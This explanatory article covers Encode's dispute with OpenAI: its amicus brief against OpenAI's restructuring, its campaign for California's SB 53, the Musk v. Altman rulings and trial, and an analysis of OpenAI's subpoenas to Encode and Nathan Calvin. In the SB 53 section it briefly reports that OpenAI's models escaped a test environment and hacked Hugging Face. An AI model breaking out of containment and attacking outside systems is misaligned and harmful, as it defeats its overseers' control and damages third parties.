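# Encode's dispute with OpenAI over its restructuring and the subpoena of Nathan Calvin

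## Encode, OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the California AI bill

Encode is a small American nonprofit that lobbies for laws on artificial intelligence. In December 2024 it asked a federal court to block the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and planned to become a more conventional for-profit business. In 2025 Encode also campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. That August, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents on both subjects from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin published an account of the demand in October, and a public argument followed over whether OpenAI had been gathering evidence or intimidating a critic.

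Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, in response to a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The measure failed, and Revanur widened the group's work to surveillance, disinformation and job losses. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode described itself as a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, with interests ranging from deepfakes to "transformative AI".

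The paid staff is much smaller. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, counted three full-time employees, including Calvin but not Revanur, who was still at college. Calvin was 29 when the dispute became public and had joined Encode in 2024, two years after leaving Stanford Law School, according to a San Francisco Standard article that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*. He was general counsel, the organization's chief lawyer, but at a group this small the job could also include legislation, and he worked on SB 53.

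### OpenAI's structure up to December 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or revenue. It relied on donations, which by OpenAI's own account (2024) came to $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Musk, plus cloud computing credits. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It put the cost at around $10 billion.

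OpenAI's solution, announced in 2019, was a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. As directors of a charity, its members owed their duty to the charity's purpose, AGI that benefits humanity, so investors had no board that answered to them. Investors still put in over $100 million in the first round, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

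OpenAI announced a plan to change this on 26 December 2024, according to Encode's court papers, or 27 December, according to OpenAI's page. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. It would issue ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and OpenAI expected these shares to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

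The nonprofit would lose control of the business. OpenAI wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also said that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

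Encode objected mainly to the transfer of control and immediately filed a brief saying so. OpenAI revised the terms of the restructuring before completing it in October 2025.

### The Musk lawsuit and some legal terms

Encode made its objection in *Musk v. Altman*, a case that Musk, by then a competitor of OpenAI, had already brought in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman of a "breach of charitable trust". Michigan Public (2026) reported that he alleged they had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission and then profited from doing so. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust, and a court order unwinding the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

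In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI responded that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control, ABC7 News reported. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the trial did not decide whether there had been a breach.

Encode took part in this case through an amicus brief, a written argument to a court from someone who is neither suing nor being sued. The judge decides whether to accept such a brief. Encode's brief supported one part of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an action until the court has decided the case.

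OpenAI demanded the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require evidence from the other and from outsiders. To get documents from an outsider, a party's lawyers use a subpoena, which they can issue in the court's name without first asking a judge. It may contain many separate demands, each called a request for production. Receiving one does not mean being accused of wrongdoing. The recipient can object in writing, and the side seeking the documents must then persuade a judge to order their release. Still, a recipient cannot safely ignore a subpoena and will usually need a lawyer.

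### SB 53

Encode's other quarrel with OpenAI began a year earlier with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that Encode co-sponsored. (In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it alongside the legislator who carries it.) The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He convened a group of experts to propose something better grounded in evidence.

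The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. Encode sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode as a main force behind a coalition of more than 20 groups that wrote to Newsom in support. OpenAI later asked for Encode's papers on the bill.

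The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which centers on "catastrophic risk". This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

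A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model from theft and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. All reports cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

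Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids retaliation against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must give those employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. Only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

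SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047. It requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they disclose, but it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records that the Senate approved an earlier version 37–0 in May 2025 and the Assembly passed the amended bill 45–7 in September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to the Office of the Governor of California's announcement (2025).

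### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August, seven weeks before the signing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor. His main request in Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, was that California consider a frontier developer compliant with its state requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". Lehane had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for capabilities that bear on national security.

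He mainly argued that California would duplicate existing work, because the European code already created requirements similar to many that the state was considering, and federal bodies, unlike a state, could run tests that need classified expertise or sensitive information. He added that a company facing different rules in every state would lose ground to Chinese rivals unlikely to obey any of them. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some 1,000 state bills could create a "patchwork" of rules. Both documents also included a request that California spare small developers, though SB 53 placed most of its requirements on large companies anyway.

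In the October thread that thezvi reproduces, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had been "trying to gut the bill by waiving all the requirements" for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. He told Goldman that he spoke out partly because of a LinkedIn post in which Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. Lehane's evidence was that the final version gave "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards."

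The record supports Kwon on the narrow point. The legislature's lists of opponents include the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups, but not OpenAI. OpenAI isn't listed among the supporters either, though its competitor Anthropic is. A year earlier, OpenAI had formally opposed another bill in a letter to the senator, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which has "OPPOSE" in its subject line. Lehane's letter to Newsom never mentions SB 53 by name.

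But the request was very broad, and the text mostly supports Calvin on this point. Lehane asked for companies to be treated as compliant with state "requirements" in general, not just those that a federal agreement or the European code already covered. His only condition on the content of a federal agreement was that it be safety-oriented. A company could have evaluated its models with CAISI, published no safety framework and reported no incidents to California, and still have counted as compliant. OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, since by its own account it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had formally committed to work with CAISI. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal a "safe harbor" aimed at the core of bills like SB 53.

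Calvin's account is incomplete. He mentioned only the federal route, but the European one is easier to defend because signatories of the code take on duties that resemble California's. The letter was also a policy recommendation to the governor, without a draft amendment, and legislators who acted on it could have added conditions.

Under the enacted law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's rules, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Developers get no exemption for signing the European code or for having an evaluation agreement with CAISI.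 The incident-reporting clause is presumably the "clearer path" that Lehane welcomed. It is unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying produced the clause, which provides only a small fraction of what he had asked for in August.

OpenAI has since changed its position on SB 53. In August 2026, a month after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents such as break-ins during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the request and stated as fact that the company had lobbied against the law the year before.

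## Encode's court brief against the restructuring and what became of it

Encode filed its brief on 27 December 2024. It supported only one of the four orders Musk had asked the court for, the one against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. The other three concerned an alleged pact to keep investors from funding OpenAI's competitors, links between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's dealings with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake.

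To win a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win the case, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors him and that the order would serve the public interest. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), but a plaintiff always needs a fair chance of winning, or at least serious questions for trial. Encode addressed only the public interest and not what Altman had promised Musk in OpenAI's early years, which was the question that decided the motion.

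Encode told the court that Musk's side had consented to the brief but OpenAI and Microsoft had not. It also declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody but Encode and its lawyers had paid to prepare or file it. The declaration covers only the brief, not Encode's general funding, which OpenAI asked about when it later cited the brief to justify its subpoena.

### What Encode argued

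Encode first argued that AI safety matters to the whole public, so a court deciding who controls OpenAI should consider it. It quoted a statement, signed by Altman and others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also cited a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Encode added that a judge could accept its argument without believing in the extinction risk, because disinformation, biased algorithms and lost jobs were already problems.

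Little of this was controversial, and it would be true whoever owned OpenAI. People who worry about AI may have no view on whether a charity or a company should build it, so Encode still needed a reason to think the new structure would make OpenAI less safe.

Encode's brief relied on the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated. Directors of a Delaware charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals, as the state's supreme court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), and OpenAI had described its own "primary fiduciary duty" as a duty to humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation instead follow the balancing rule in section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, and they owe no duty to anyone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Encode concluded that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate" after the restructuring.

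That is a serious point, but Encode overstated the contrast. PBC directors do not have to put profit first, and shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to weigh the public benefit. Ordinary citizens normally cannot sue a charity's directors, because that job falls to the state attorney general. The December plan would mainly have changed who could hold OpenAI's managers to the mission. They would have answered to a board with shareholders to satisfy, while the nonprofit's board would have run only the charity. Encode's argument therefore depends heavily on the nonprofit giving up control.

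Encode gave two examples of safeguards that the public would lose. One was the promise in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Encode asked how a for-profit company that owed its investors a return could legally do this. A PBC probably could, because the balancing rule lets its directors put the public benefit ahead of profit in a particular case. But its investors would have strong reason to resist, and there would be no charity's board above the directors to insist on it. The promise was also already weak, because the charter left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and gave outsiders no way to enforce them.

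The other example was the board's power over investors' stakes. In a 2022 text message that OpenAI had published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode said that this would be impossible after the restructuring. That loss is caused by the switch to ordinary shares at least as much as by the transfer of control. A nonprofit that still appointed the company's directors could not simply cancel shareholders' equity, so OpenAI could meet Encode's main demand and still lose this safeguard.

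Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, and that the shares OpenAI was offering the nonprofit could not make up for losing it. A charity can ordinarily sell what it owns for a fair price, but Encode saw no fair price for a say over a one-time transformation of society. It relied on OpenAI's own warning to investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and on Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once".

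This argument depends on the forecasts. If several companies end up building AGI, control over one of them would be very valuable, but it could still be given a price. The objection also no longer applies if the nonprofit keeps control. Encode's reasoning would rule out a sale to any for-profit buyer, including Musk, who in February 2025 offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of investors.

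OpenAI justified the conversion by its need for capital. On this view, a laboratory that cannot afford to compete will have little influence over how anyone builds AGI, and a nonprofit with a huge shareholding can do more good than one that controls a company that has fallen behind. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said at the 2026 trial that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. These are good reasons to issue ordinary shares but weaker reasons to take control away from the nonprofit, and OpenAI later issued ordinary shares while leaving the nonprofit in control.

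Two well-known computer scientists backed Encode in its press release of 29 December, though neither signed the brief. Encode (2024) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, as saying that OpenAI had received "numerous tax and other benefits" as a nonprofit. He said that letting it tear up its promises when they became inconvenient would send a very bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing". The judge's concerns turned out to be closer to Hinton's remark about tax, which Encode's brief did not develop, than to anything about extinction.

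### The March 2025 ruling

Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general, who was reviewing the restructuring. At a hearing on 4 February 2025, the judge criticized Musk's filings as vague and broad and indicated she would probably deny his request. She also said that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). On 4 March she denied all four orders he wanted.

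The claim over the conversion depended on whether Musk's donations, which the judge put at more than $44 million, had created a charitable trust or a contract that bound OpenAI to use the money as a nonprofit. No contract or gift document set out such terms, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he had written that he would stop funding OpenAI until it made a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman had replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. The judge called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

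She was more receptive on the public interest. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing or remedying a breach of it would serve the public. She cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which state that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its technology would benefit the public. In her view, an injunction would serve the public to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit put those aims at risk. She also saw irreparable harm "when the public's money is used to fund a non-profit's conversion", a reference to the tax deductions that donors receive. She offered to try the claim in the fall of 2025. The full case might otherwise have waited until 2027 or 2028.

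NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) reported that Joseph Grundfest of Stanford read this as a finding that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence. The judge had to discuss the public interest because it is part of the test for an injunction, and nearly everything favorable she wrote depends on the words "if a trust was created". Some commentators therefore seem to have read too much into the order when they treated it as an invitation to the attorneys general to step in.

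The order also shows little sign of Encode's influence. The judge did not mention the brief. Her conclusion on the public interest resembles Encode's, but she based it on trust law, OpenAI's founding documents and the use of tax-deductible donations, and did not discuss the dangers of AGI or section 365.

Twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief in April 2025, also arguing that the nonprofit should keep control. The judge refused it, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. By then she was considering motions to dismiss, when a court generally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they amount to a valid legal claim, so new facts from outsiders are of little use. Encode had filed its brief when she was considering the public interest, and it drew mainly on statutes and OpenAI's published statements. The judge probably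 treated the two briefs differently more because of their timing than their quality.

### OpenAI keeps nonprofit control

With no injunction in place, the attorneys general of Delaware and California became the main obstacle to the restructuring. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both officials had the power to protect charitable assets, while Musk was struggling to establish that he had it too. Encode also appealed to them in April 2025, when it joined *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter urging the two officials to stop the transfer of control. Its signatories included Hinton, Russell and former OpenAI employees.

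On 5 May OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The for-profit would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would keep control of it and also become a large shareholder. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

Encode and other critics wanted to know what "control" would mean in practice. In August Encode joined another open letter to OpenAI, published at openai-transparency.org. The signatories asked whether the company would keep a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, whether it would keep the caps on investors' returns, and whether it still stood by its promise to stop competing. They also asked it to publish the operating agreement of its existing for-profit.

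OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft holds about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

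The conditions went well beyond the shareholding:

- The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.

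Encode got much of what it had asked for in December 2024. The nonprofit did not sell control, which removes the objection about price. The rule on safety decisions addresses the complaint about section 365 more directly than continued control alone would have, because it suspends the balancing of profit against benefit on the questions that worried Encode. That balancing still applies to other decisions.

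The foundation's control matters only if its board will use it. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The conditions require only a little more separation between the two boards over time.

Other safeguards did not survive. The caps on profit are gone, and the foundation has exchanged its claim to all profit above them for a fixed share of the company and the chance of more. The power to cancel all equity also has no obvious place in a company with ordinary shares. The main conditions cover control and safety oversight, but not the charter's promise to stop competing.

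None of these results can be traced specifically to Encode. Its brief did not win an injunction, and by the time OpenAI changed course, former employees, academics, charities and a co-founder who was suing the company had also opposed the restructuring. Taylor's explanation mostly cites the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court to block the deal. Encode may have helped persuade them, but nothing they published shows that it did.

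### The trial

Musk's claim reached a jury in Oakland on 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI had completed the restructuring, which made it harder to see what a victory would achieve. Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting'* that ten days before the case reached the jury, Gonzalez Rogers had doubted whether she had the authority to grant the relief Musk wanted. Among other things, he was asking for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

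AI safety, the central concern of Encode's brief, barely came up at trial. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. She said there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) also reported that she found the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company while warning about the dangers of OpenAI's.

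The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and OpenAI argued that it had spent his donations long before that period began. Musk replied that he recognized the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so they never considered the question that the judge had called a toss-up.

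Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge suggested he would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding. No ruling on an appeal had been publicly reported by late November 2026. By then the two sides were preparing for a separate trial in Texas, set for March 2027, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the AI chatbot market, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

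## What OpenAI demanded from Calvin and Encode, and how they answered

By the summer of 2025, *Musk v. Altman* included OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, which gave OpenAI its best legal argument for asking whether Encode was working with him.

### OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI (2025), which Musk was suing, filed counterclaims against him and his AI company, xAI. They centered on a $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group of investors that included xAI. Musk's lawyer had sent the offer to OpenAI's board on 10 February, six days after the hearing on Musk's request for an injunction.

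OpenAI called this a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring. It said that the letter included no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. It also said that one investor, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and had suggested on television that the real aim was to obtain discovery and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. The board rejected the offer four days after it arrived.

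OpenAI based two legal claims on the bid, unfair competition and interference with its business relationships. It asked for damages and an order forbidding further interference. It described the bid as the latest episode in a "years-long campaign of harassment" to show that Musk was likely to do something similar again. The earlier episodes it cited included his posts on X attacking the company, a demand for its records, a lawsuit he withdrew the day before a hearing, and his support in 2023 for a six-month moratorium on developing AI more advanced than GPT-4.

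OpenAI did not allege in April that Musk was secretly paying or directing its critics, though evidence of that would have fitted this account well. It named no advocacy group as a participant in the campaign, although Encode had filed its brief more than three months earlier.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face the counterclaims, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring, but in a post that thezvi reproduces, he accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to seek information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided that its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored.

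### How the subpoenas arrived

OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin wrote that he and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday night when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with the papers. He told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

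Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputed that the visit should have been a surprise. He said OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor and that deputies commonly work part-time as process servers, the people who deliver legal papers. He had also been told that the server phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Both accounts may be largely true. Futurism, summarizing an earlier San Francisco Standard report, wrote that Calvin had received strange calls for several days before the deputy served him in Washington. This makes it more likely that somebody phoned ahead, but it does not show that the callers explained what they wanted or agreed on a time with Calvin. Kwon was also relaying what others had told him.

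Subpoenas to people outside a lawsuit are also normally delivered by hand. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before a magistrate judge let it use FedEx (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*). The deputy's visit, however alarming for Calvin, is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to intimidate him, and the contents of the subpoena matter more.

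The public first learned of these demands in September, when the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin and other critics. Its story focused on Musk and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Gizmodo reported Calvin's response that he had no such documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI seemed to have trouble believing that Encode was "an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this".

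Calvin did not publicize the demand for documents on SB 53 until 10 October, 11 days after Newsom signed the bill. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the negotiations to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". In his thread on X, he accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode, had no role in SB 53 and had never spoken to the group.

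### The nine requests

Kwon replied the same day and published the list of requests so that people could judge it for themselves. There were nine:

- Requests 1–4 and 8 concerned ties to Musk. They covered any role he had in forming Encode, any coordination with him in its advocacy about OpenAI, communications with him about OpenAI or the lawsuit, any money from him, and any part he played in the August open letter about the restructuring.
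- Request 5 was for documents sufficient to show all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution.
- Request 6 was for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it.
- Request 7 was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any about coordination with Musk.
- Request 9 was for all documents and communications about the February bid or any other actual or contemplated bid for OpenAI.

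The list refers to "You or ENCODE", so it appears to come from the subpoena to Calvin. He said the one sent to Encode's corporate address covered its funders and its communications with Musk, which suggests a narrower demand. But Kwon later described the SB 53 request as part of "the subpoena to Encode", so it is unclear how much the two subpoenas differed.

The Musk requests also named Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined his lawsuit. Requests 2 and 3 extended to Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that organized the 2023 moratorium letter. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover, according to court filings described by Fortune (2026), although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the offer or made a bid. That approach may explain why the requests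 covered Meta.

These requests at least have a visible connection to the counterclaims, but some, such as Request 1, go further than that connection justifies. Encode was already about three years old in 2023, when OpenAI says Musk's campaign began.

Requests 5, 6 and 7 were not limited to Musk, his companies or any other competitor. Request 7 covered everything on the bill and mentioned Musk only as an example, after the word "including". Request 6 did not mention him. Read literally, it covered Encode's drafts of its amicus brief, its letters to the attorneys general and even its copies of OpenAI's own announcements. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so the main thing it could learn was what its critics knew and were saying to one another. At the time, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring.

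Calvin wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests names these groups, but he fairly describes what requests 6 and 7 would have covered. Request 7 would have covered a text to a senator's office about an amendment to SB 53, or a message asking a student volunteer to call that office. Request 6 would have covered an exchange with a former OpenAI employee about the restructuring, and request 7 would have covered one about the bill's whistleblower protections. Both requests applied whether or not Calvin had mentioned Musk in the messages.

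### What the law allows

Documents demanded in a lawsuit must be relevant to a claim or defense. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a document does not have to prove anything by itself. The demand must also be proportional. A judge weighs the burden of producing the documents against how much they would help settle the dispute and how much is at stake, and considers whether the party demanding them could get them more easily elsewhere.

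OpenAI had already lost a dispute over the breadth of a discovery request in February 2025, when a federal judge in California refused it access to evidence from a copyright case against Meta (Keckley, 2025, *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*). The judge wrote that the "broad swath of information" OpenAI wanted was not proportional to its needs in its own case.

People and groups outside a lawsuit get extra protection because the dispute is not theirs. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who issue a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid putting undue burden or expense on the recipient, and a court can penalize lawyers who don't. If a judge orders an outsider to produce documents despite its objection, the order must protect the outsider from significant expense.

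An advocacy group can also invoke associational privilege, a First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of its members, donors and internal communications. The doctrine goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied the privilege when private litigants demanded a political campaign's internal messages.

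Under *Perry*, the group must first show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from joining or working with it, for example by exposing them to harassment. If the group shows this, a court can order disclosure only if the side that wants the documents shows that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored and that it cannot get the information another way.

Requests 4, 5 and 7 fare very differently under these rules.

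Request 4 concerned money from Musk. If Musk had paid a group that then supported his motion, that would help OpenAI argue that he was running a broad campaign. Both of OpenAI's legal claims are about the bid, so the request's link to them is indirect, but it is probably enough for relevance. The burden is small for a group of Encode's size, which presumably has few large donors. Encode could have argued that OpenAI should ask Musk first. It could also have objected to the words "contemplated" and "indirectly", since a charity may not know where its donors got their money. A judge would probably still have enforced some version of the request. Calvin said that no such funding existed, so in practice there was little to dispute.

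**Request 5** asked Encode to identify all its funders. This would also have been easy to answer. OpenAI wanted only documents "sufficient to show" the funders, so a spreadsheet might have been enough. But most of the names would have had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's best argument for the request is that Musk could have sent money through an intermediary that Encode did not recognize as his, which only a full list would reveal.

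However, donor lists are close to the core of what the First Amendment protects. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the attorney general, because the state was collecting far more names than it needed. That case concerned a government rule rather than a subpoena, but a similar objection applies to demanding every donor's name in order to find a few. Encode would still have had to show that disclosure might deter its donors, some of whom could fear antagonizing OpenAI. A judge could have limited the request to donors linked to Musk or allowed only OpenAI's outside lawyers to see the names.

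Request 7, which concerned SB 53, was barely relevant to the case. OpenAI's account of Musk's campaign in its counterclaims does not mention the bill, and Musk's lawsuit was about promises made when OpenAI was founded. Proof that Musk had secretly organized support for SB 53 might have had some value, but OpenAI could have limited its request to that.

Complying would have been a heavy burden because Encode had campaigned for the bill with a large coalition, so a lawyer would have had to search months of emails, texts and drafts and remove anything privileged. The legislature was also still considering the bill, and OpenAI would have received its opponents' lobbying strategy while the strategy was still useful.

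Associational privilege would have strongly protected Encode's internal discussions of strategy. It may not have covered messages to legislators and other outsiders, because the court in *Perry* limited its ruling to internal campaign communications. For those messages, Encode would have had to rely more on objections about relevance and burden. Even so, a judge seems unlikely to have enforced request 7 as OpenAI wrote it.

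### The magistrate judge's order

Calvin also wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. Magistrate judges often handle disputes over evidence for the trial judge. The reported order is narrower than readers of his thread might assume.

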